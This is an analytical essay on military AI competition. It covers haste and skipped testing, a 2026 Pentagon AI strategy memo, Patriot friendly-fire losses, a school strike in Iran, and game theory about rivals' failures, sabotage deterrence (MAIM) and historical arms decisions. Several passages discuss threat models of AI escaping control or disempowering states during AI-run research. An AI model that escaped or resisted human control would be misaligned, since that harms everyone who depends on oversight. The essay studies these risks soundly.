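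Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, worries about two kinds of haste. One is an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates more of its decisions to keep up with the other. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) compares this to automated trading, which has contributed to sudden market crashes. Financial regulators can halt trading for a few minutes, but nobody has that power over states at war. The other is haste in development, because Scharre fears that governments that believe they are in a race will skip tests. He nevertheless thinks "arms race" is the wrong term, since AI research took only about 0.7 per cent of the US defence budget in 2020.

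Scharre's example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so schedules can lead to shortcuts even without a close rival.

A single software update can put the same flaw in every copy of a weapon at once, a danger that a badly designed aircraft doesn't have. Scharre warns in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that such a failure could turn large numbers of weapons on friendly forces before anyone regained control.

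The benefit of taking such risks depends on how long a country's lead lasts. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a particular weapon. If armed forces can easily adapt commercial AI, it will spread quickly, and a country that skips tests to be first will gain only a brief advantage. If military uses need much specialised work, the leaders could stay ahead for longer, and falling behind would be more harmful.

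### Whether armed forces reject weapons they can't trust

Unlike companies selling chatbots, armed forces can lose battles if their AI is unreliable, which gives them an additional reason to avoid it. Scharre accepts much of this argument. Commanders want weapons they can trust and effective control over their own troops, and military specifications often make equipment tougher than its civilian equivalent.

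The argument works best for common failures, which show up in training. Suppose a new air-defence system stops 95 of every 100 missiles, compared with 80 for the old one, but shoots down a friendly airliner once in every 100,000 hours of operation. A commander who watches both in a 100-hour exercise has a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing the improvement but no such accident. The new system will also do better in most battles. The wish to win therefore pushes armed forces towards systems that perform well on average, but it may do little to protect them from rare, catastrophic failures.

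Armed forces also tolerate accidents that would ruin a company. Scharre reports that accidents caused nearly 32 per cent of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020. A slow bureaucracy does not guarantee thorough testing either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, but the Pentagon started producing it before its first test flight.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

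On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Hegseth calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't say whether "alignment" means the alignment of AI systems or agreement among the department's offices.

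Seven lead projects are meant to set the pace. They range from chatbots for three million staff to AI agents that help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). The memorandum backs its call for speed with specific measures:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Speed | Monthly reports on how quickly the lead projects deploy and update their systems |
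| First results | A demonstration by intended users within six months |
| New commercial models | Deployment within 30 days of public release, as a main criterion in buying models |
| Funding | Decisions based mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions |
| Exercises | A funding review for those that make no meaningful use of AI |
| Rules | A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law |

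Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas from which the department must remove "blockers". In a speech three days later, he said that barriers in these areas "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Treating testing delays as a danger to military operations is reasonable up to a point, because soldiers can die waiting for a system that would have saved them.

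But the measures reveal a delay in the next monthly report, while a rare flaw may not appear until a war. The unclassified memorandum sets no limit on how often a system may fail. Its measure of mission impact would probably expose a system that fails every day, but not one that fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses. Ruling out a flaw that rare within the 30 days allowed for a new model would take about 10,000 failure-free trials a day.

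Hegseth also applies the same judgement about risk to every system. That judgement is easy to defend for a program that summarises documents, since a person can correct its mistakes, but much harder to defend for agents that help to choose targets. The memorandum gives no evidence for it in either case. Scharre had argued the opposite in *Foreign Affairs* (2019), writing that the real danger for each country was a rush by everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not falling behind.

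### What followed, and the case for speed

The department had already opened GenAI.mil, its site for commercial models, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and Hegseth announced that xAI's Grok would join it in January. In March the Pentagon made Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, a "program of record", a long-term status meant to secure its funding. The U.S. Navy adopted an AI strategy that would "push risk determinations to the lowest level". Officers close to a system may understand it best, but their superiors are also measuring their speed.

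The memorandum also requires contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a supplier's AI. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) foresaw a conflict with the safety limits companies place on their models. That conflict came in February, when Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that frontier models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI soon agreed to supply models for classified work, on terms it said included similar limits. A supplier that holds back because of reliability therefore has to expect a competitor to replace it.

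Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, defended the strategy by saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era", as reported in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. A better defence is that some kinds of speed make systems safer. The Pentagon has traditionally fixed a weapon's requirements at the start, then built and tested it before handing it to troops, who may discover serious faults when it is too late to change the design. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces several military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop software. Hegseth wants developers to hear from operators "within days not years", which should help them find common faults early, though they would still need to search for rare ones.

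The two aims can be combined. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for programme managers by Courtney, a Navy officer, proposes ways to carry out the memorandum while adding adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI* (Cummings, 2026) uses the failures of self-driving cars to argue for wider partnerships to test AI in weapons. But testing needs staff, and Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing by about half in May 2025.

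The Barrier Removal Board can't waive tests that Congress requires by law. It could in principle set aside parts of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for rigorous testing, because the directive is department policy. The National Defense University's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that committees in both houses of Congress wrote provisions on AI oversight and assessment into their versions of the 2026 defence bill. The board couldn't waive any of these requirements that become law.

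### Chinese military writing

Chinese officers have described the same pressure. Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College wrote in 2016 that AI would disrupt the rules of war, and Chinese scholars have discussed a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to direct. Elsa Kania's study of this literature, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Chinese military's science and technology commission, who warned that those who failed to disrupt others would be disrupted themselves. Kania thought the People's Liberation Army (PLA) might be more willing than the US military to take people out of decisions, partly because it had trouble recruiting skilled operators. But its leaders insist on central control, which gives them a reason to distrust machines that act alone.

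Later writing is more cautious. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war. The writers, from the armed forces and the defence industry, worried about poor military data, weak testing, insecure networks and systems that commanders might not be able to trust. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so its shortage of combat data is worse than the Pentagon's.

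In a 2021 position paper for the United Nations, the Chinese government urged states not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of this shows how thoroughly the PLA tests its systems. Researchers may stress problems in journal articles to win funding, and a government that is behind in a technology has an interest in asking others for restraint. But the articles do weaken the assumption that China will ignore reliability. The US National Security Commission on AI predicted in 2021 that Russia and China would probably field less thoroughly tested systems than the United States. If American officials use that prediction to justify cutting their own tests, Chinese officers could point to those cuts to justify testing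 less themselves.

### The Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system uses radar to track aircraft and missiles and fires interceptors at them. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that one of its engineers told him the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where it is much easier to mistake a friend for an enemy.

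Early studies found the Patriot's automatic mode too brittle for use against aircraft, and when the Army introduced the system in 1984, it told units not to use that mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired ballistic missiles that flew too fast for operators to handle the details of each interception, so crews switched to automatic. The Army came out of the war confident in the system. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against this trust but persuaded nobody, and the Army then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

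On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew after classifying the plane as a radar-homing missile. Commanders then kept launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode couldn't fire until someone had rechecked the target. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and one fired at once. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to a US Navy F-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

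The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened coalition forces, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Patriot shot down roughly one friendly plane for every 20,000. These errors were very rare per flight, but they made up two of the Patriot's 11 engagements. The board noted that Patriot radars had observed friendly aircraft so many times that even a tiny chance of error would eventually cause a loss.

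Hawley blames blind trust in the machine and training that drilled crews in routines instead of judgement. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) call such over-reliance automation bias. The Patriot's failures show how a fast enemy weapon can push an army to automate, and how early success can make people forget why they were wary of automation. They are not evidence that a race led anyone to release a system too soon, because the Army had already used the Patriot for 19 years.

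After the second loss, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive before permission can be given, so in Hawley's view the decision took the Patriot out of the fight. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. The decision supports the argument that armed forces reject weapons they can't trust, but it came only after the Patriot had killed three airmen on its own side. The Army later taught crews to question the system, though Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

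### The Minab school strike

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 within a month with the help of Maven, which analyses data from satellites, drones and other sources to identify possible targets. On the first morning, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab, according to an Associated Press (2026) reconstruction.

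Other public evidence supports this finding. *Pentagon elevates investigation into Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes a video of what experts think is an American Tomahawk missile landing near the school, and Reuters confirmed the location from satellite images. Iranian officials say that more than 175 children and teachers died, though other counts are lower. In May, a US commander said that the school was on an active cruise missile base, which made the investigation complex (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). By 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

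Explanations of the mistake come mostly from unnamed officials. One told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*). The New York Times reported that the strike relied on outdated targeting data, which Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called a failure to take all feasible precautions. Officials said that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame but thought human error more likely, according to the Oman Observer's version of the Times report, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Another official told CNN that the failures went back years and may have involved several layers of mistakes.

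The most direct evidence of haste also comes from anonymous sources. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three people told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the platform that the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If this account is right, the mistake was the reverse of automation bias, because people overrode a valid warning from the software.

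Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike, as Outlook India reported in September, and nothing the Pentagon has published contradicts this. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new emphasis on protecting civilians. Maven supported almost all American strikes in the war, so it probably played some part in this one, but no public evidence shows what that part was. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped Maven's users identify points of interest without creating targets itself. Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

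Outdated records can lead to deaths even without AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, partly because military databases still showed the embassy at its old address. AI increases the number of records that commanders can act on. Suppose one target record in 1,000 is dangerously wrong and nobody rechecks any of them. A campaign that strikes 50 targets a day has about a 5 per cent chance each day of hitting at least one wrong target, but at 1,000 targets a day the chance is about 63 per cent. Software that finds targets faster therefore requires more checking, even if it makes no more mistakes per target than people do.

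The attackers chose the date, so they had far more time to check targets selected in advance than a Patriot crew has with a missile on its way. If commanders did skip checks for speed, Iran's AI was not the reason. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Slowing a rival down would not reduce haste that comes from this belief rather than from fear of the rival.

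Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, objects that the Pentagon made Maven permanent without requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, finds that civilian harm increased when the US military began using AI for targeting in Somalia, and sees no evidence that the AI reduced it. The number and type of strikes may have changed at the same time, so the increase doesn't show that AI was the cause, but it counts against the claim that faster targeting is automatically more precise.

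The Pentagon reacted very differently to the two failures. Commanders restricted the Patriot within days after its mistakes killed American and British airmen, whereas Maven gained permanent status the month after the Minab strike killed Iranian children. This is partly because investigators had traced the 2003 losses to the Patriot and had not blamed Maven for the school strike. But armed forces also have a much stronger reason to stop using a faulty weapon when it kills their own pilots than when it kills people on the other side.

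## Hoping that a rival's system fails or succeeds

Whether a country should hope that a rival's system fails depends on the kind of failure. When a Patriot missile system shot down a coalition plane in 2003, Iraq could only benefit, but if an automated system started a nuclear war by mistake, both sides would suffer.

### Ranking the outcomes

As in the matching example, L is what a country loses if the rival's system works, and D is what it loses in a shared catastrophe.

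| What happens to the rival's system | Effect on the other country |
|---|---|
| It never works | None |
| It breaks in testing | None at first, but the rival may repair it and deploy it later |
| It breaks in use and harms only the rival | None, or a gain if the harm weakens an enemy |
| It works | A loss of L |
| It breaks in use and harms everyone | A loss of D |

An enemy might most want the system to break in use and harm only its owner. But nobody can be sure in advance that the harm won't spread to others, so it is safer to hope that the system never works.

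That hope is gone once the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival's system has a probability p of causing a shared catastrophe and otherwise works, the other country's expected loss is (1 − p)L + pD, where L is its loss if the system works and D is its loss in a catastrophe. Each extra percentage point of risk adds (D − L)/100 to the expected loss, or 9.9 if L is 10 and D is 1,000. The country should therefore want the system to work if D is larger than L, and to fail if L is larger.

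Some failures may harm only the rival. Suppose a share s of failures harms everyone and the rest do the country no harm. The country should then hope the rival's system succeeds if sD is larger than L. With the same figures, this is true when more than 1 failure in 100 harms everyone, or more than 1 in 10 if D is only 100.

The ranking also affects whether a country should tell an enemy about a flaw in the enemy's system. An army that finds such a flaw would normally keep it secret so that it could exploit it in a war. But if the system is already in use, the flaw could cause a shared catastrophe, and D exceeds L, the army may do better to warn the enemy.

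Most people would consider human extinction worse than defeat, but a government may care mainly about its own survival. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a superintelligence outside human control could disempower both the United States and China, which for China would be no better than American dominance. A government that cares only about keeping power would then see D and L as about equal, and would hardly care whether the American system worked. The difference would matter a great deal to its citizens, because they could survive a foreign victory but might not survive an AI takeover.

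The risks that leaders accept suggest how they compare the two. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials might tolerate a chance of 10 per cent or more of losing control of an AI system to avoid falling behind. If defeat were otherwise certain, that would put D at less than ten times L, as in the earlier example of autonomous weapons. By contrast, they say, Arthur Compton would accept no more than three chances in a million that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. That limit implies that he considered such a catastrophe about 330,000 times as bad as giving up the test. But Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test, so giving it up would have been far less bad than losing the war.

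### Giving a rival safety techniques

If D exceeds L and the rival will deploy anyway, a technique that makes its system less likely to fail also protects the country that supplies it. Sharing can backfire if the rival then deploys a system it would have held back, which is a form of risk compensation. It can also backfire if the technique makes the system more powerful. Suppose L is 10 and the technique cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent:

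| Cost of a catastrophe (D) | Benefit to the giver if the rival will deploy anyway | If the rival had a 50% chance of deploying, sharing backfires when that chance rises above | If the rival will deploy anyway, sharing backfires when L rises above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 66% | 14.7 |
| 1,000 | 49.5 | 92% | 62.1 |

The worse the catastrophe, the more boldness or extra power the giver can put up with.

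RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites as a precedent the United States' cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links during the Cold War. These locks prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group, show that American officials had their own reasons for wanting the locks, since they worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone mentally ill might try to fire one. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), President Kennedy ordered locks for every American nuclear weapon placed with NATO commands.

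That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The Americans seem to have shared the idea and the reasons for it, but not the designs. The Soviet Union later fitted locks of its own, though it is hard to say how much the American example influenced this. The case is good evidence that a country can safely tell a rival which safeguards are worth having, but weaker evidence for handing over working technology.

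Locks are also unusually easy to share because they don't make a bomb more destructive. Many AI safety techniques are harder to share. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, including to an army. RAND therefore thinks it may be safer to avoid technical matters and talk to China about managing risks and reporting incidents.

Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to European allies until there were plans to fit the locks. The locks made each weapon safer, but they also removed an objection to sending more. The Soviet Union gained from the added safety but not from having more weapons near its borders.

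### Deterrence by sabotage

In "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a country can't safely hope that a rival close to superintelligence will fail or succeed. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, every other state is at its mercy. They therefore expect states to stop such projects by sabotage. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate.

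They most want to deter AI research done entirely by AI. In their illustration, a developer makes 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. They think a developer who ran the process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses. States would start by spying on a developer's messages and staff, then secretly corrupt its training runs or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of its data centres, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. To keep the stand-off stable, governments would agree to leave data centres unfortified, build them far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

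Secret sabotage that damages a system without stopping its deployment may turn a fairly safe system into a fragile one. This would leave the other country worse off, because a catastrophe would harm it more than the rival's success. Suppose its loss is L = 10 if the rival deploys the system without a catastrophe and D = 1,000 if there is one. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, its expected loss is 109. If a failed attempt at sabotage raised that chance to 15 per cent, the expected loss would be 158.5. Sabotage would then be worthwhile only if it had more than a 31 per cent chance of stopping the project, even before counting the risk of war.

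Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a country loses the same thing whether it halts its project or has it sabotaged, while carrying on gives it at least some chance of success. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the threat would still be useful because a determined country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. Rivals could also steer it away from the riskiest methods by threatening to sabotage projects that use them. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would carry on despite such a response, but if one did, the threat would have slowed the race without deterring that state.

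Another objection is that rivals would not know when to act. David Abecassis argued that AI-run research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put this at months or years, and that a threat can work without a precise threshold. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would lead to nuclear retaliation, and no rival has brought down its power grid. But AI-run research is likely to arrive gradually. AI systems already help to develop their successors, and no obvious line separates this help from research done without people. A developer could approach the threshold in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war.

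Rehman and colleagues also feared that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, and that inspections and an agreed escalation ladder would reduce it. Their defence is reasonable if governments adopt the inspections, but governments that adopt only the sabotage will have attacks prepared that a false alarm could trigger, and no better information than before.

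Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Because the United States and China both have them, either would take a much larger risk by bombing the other's data centres.

Delaney estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows AI by at least six months. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then resort to serious sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. These are personal judgements, and lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15 per cent, while raising each by ten would increase it to 39 per cent.

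Sabotage also requires weak security. Delaney notes that people who favour it should not want AI companies to adopt the strongest protection against hackers. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. It would be difficult to protect a laboratory from other hackers while leaving it vulnerable to a rival state's.

### Hoping for a small disaster

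Some people hope for a "warning shot", a failure small enough to survive but alarming enough to make developers slow down. This is a gamble because a catastrophic failure could come first. If a system's limited failures are ten times as common as its catastrophic ones, its first failure still has a one-in-eleven chance of being catastrophic. A failure in testing would be much safer, but the developer might keep it secret.

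Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a warning shot could even speed up the race, because a higher estimate of D raises the saviour premium for a developer that thinks its own system is safer. In the earlier example, doubling D from 1,000 to 2,000 would raise that premium from 20 to 40. Tan makes an exception for a disaster severe enough to make governments impose liability on developers or force the winner to share its gains.

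The events of 2026 support only part of this prediction. After the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI paused some of its work and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and six companies accepted audits. Developers became more careful in some ways, but by early December they had not agreed to any limit on speed.

This is a weak test of Tan's argument. The attack was far less serious than the disasters he has in mind, such as an AI system cutting off power to hospitals. It was also only one of Amodei's reasons for proposing to pace AI, and five months is a short time in which to pass laws or negotiate with China. The incident does show that a failure can lead companies to check their systems more carefully without persuading them that they can slow down.

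### The hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. American officials then had to decide whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". It would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and adding more deuterium would make it more powerful.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported on the hydrogen bomb in October to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme. All its members hoped that "by one means or another, the development of these weapons can be avoided", but they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. The physicist Hans Bethe, who later worked on the bomb, had hoped it would prove impossible.

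Bethe hoped that the laws of physics ruled out a hydrogen bomb, which would protect the United States and the Soviet Union equally and permanently, unlike a breakdown in a rival's machine. But the General Advisory Committee warned that only an actual test would settle whether one could be built. The United States would therefore have to go most of the way towards building its own bomb to learn whether it was safe from a Soviet one, and a successful test would show the Soviet Union that it could be done. Six members of the committee concluded that humanity would be better off without such a demonstration.

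Most of the argument was about how much a Soviet monopoly would matter, which is the L in the ranking. The same six scientists thought that if the Soviet Union used the Super, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable" in *The United States Military Position* (1949). The six scientists also thought the Super was a new kind of threat to humanity. That fits somewhat awkwardly with their view that existing weapons were an adequate answer to it, but the two claims are compatible if deterring an attack takes much less destruction than the Super could cause.

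The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission disagreed too. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), three advised President Truman not to develop the bomb at that time. One of them, Henry Smyth, added that a decision not to build it would be easier to reverse than a decision to build it. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about arms control and build the bomb if that failed. Dean objected that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

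The commissioners also warned Truman of a shared catastrophe, in which as few as ten of the bombs might release enough radioactivity to pollute the atmosphere dangerously. Later that month Strauss wrote in a *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that, according to new studies, it would take many hundreds. He thought the danger lay in human behaviour rather than in the weapon itself.

Two members of the advisory committee, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested a middle course in which the United States would invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the weapon. They thought it highly probable that existing methods could detect another country's test, so a pledge might work even without inspections. If the Soviet Union broke it, the United States would still have its atomic bombs while it caught up. Their proposal resembles a stag hunt, with early detection limiting the harm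 from misplaced trust.

On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to find out whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible (Truman, 1950). In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said that work on it would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Some of his advisers had asked whether a programme to test feasibility would prejudge the larger decisions. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's review of strategy that Truman ordered the same day, quotes their question.

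It was right to ask whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, because scientists still could not say in August 1950, according to Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program*. Early in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked. By 1952 Foster, then acting defence secretary, was asking for a new review of the effort in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* because progress had been so significant. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device that November.

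The Soviet Union had started its own research before Truman's decision. It tested a bomb containing some hydrogen fuel in 1953 and a design comparable to the American one in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet designers, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, restraint would not have prevented a Soviet bomb, but the United States still might not have needed to build first. It had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, and if Fermi and Rabi were right about detection, it could have waited for evidence of a Soviet test, though it would then have been behind for a few years.

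### Missile defence in the 1980s

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited missile defences, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. In March 1983 President Reagan nevertheless proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. David Parnas, a software engineer, joined a panel advising the Pentagon on the computing the shield would need, and resigned in June 1985.

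Parnas explained in a set of short essays why nobody could trust the software. Its designers could not know what missiles and decoys it would face, because the enemy would choose them. They could not test it realistically without a nuclear war. Large programs normally become reliable only after people have used them and fixed the errors they find, but a war would be over in less than two hours, leaving no time for corrections. Parnas claimed that the United States could never be confident that the shield would work, not that it was certain to fail.

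Parnas also pointed out that this uncertainty affected the two sides differently. The Americans couldn't give up their missiles for a shield they didn't trust, and the Soviet Union couldn't assume that the shield would fail. Suppose Soviet planners believed that 100 warheads had to get through to deter an attack. If the shield had an 80 per cent chance of stopping nothing and a 20 per cent chance of stopping nine warheads in ten, they would need 1,000 warheads to be sure that 100 got through, so a shield that would probably fail could still lead them to aim ten times as many warheads at the United States.

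Soviet leaders took the shield seriously. In 1985 they approved long-term research on missile defences. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev insisted that the Americans confine research on the shield to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and they left without agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons. The United States never built the shield, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as an example of how hard it is to defend against nuclear attack.

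Soviet scientists had meanwhile been arguing that decoys and extra missiles could defeat a shield for much less than the shield would cost to build. Sakharov, by then free after years of internal exile, urged Gorbachev's government to stop making arms cuts depend on the American programme. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped that condition for medium-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed a treaty banning them in December. He had several reasons for dropping it. The scientists' advice was much safer than hoping that the American software would fail, because cheap countermeasures would protect the Soviet Union even if the software worked.
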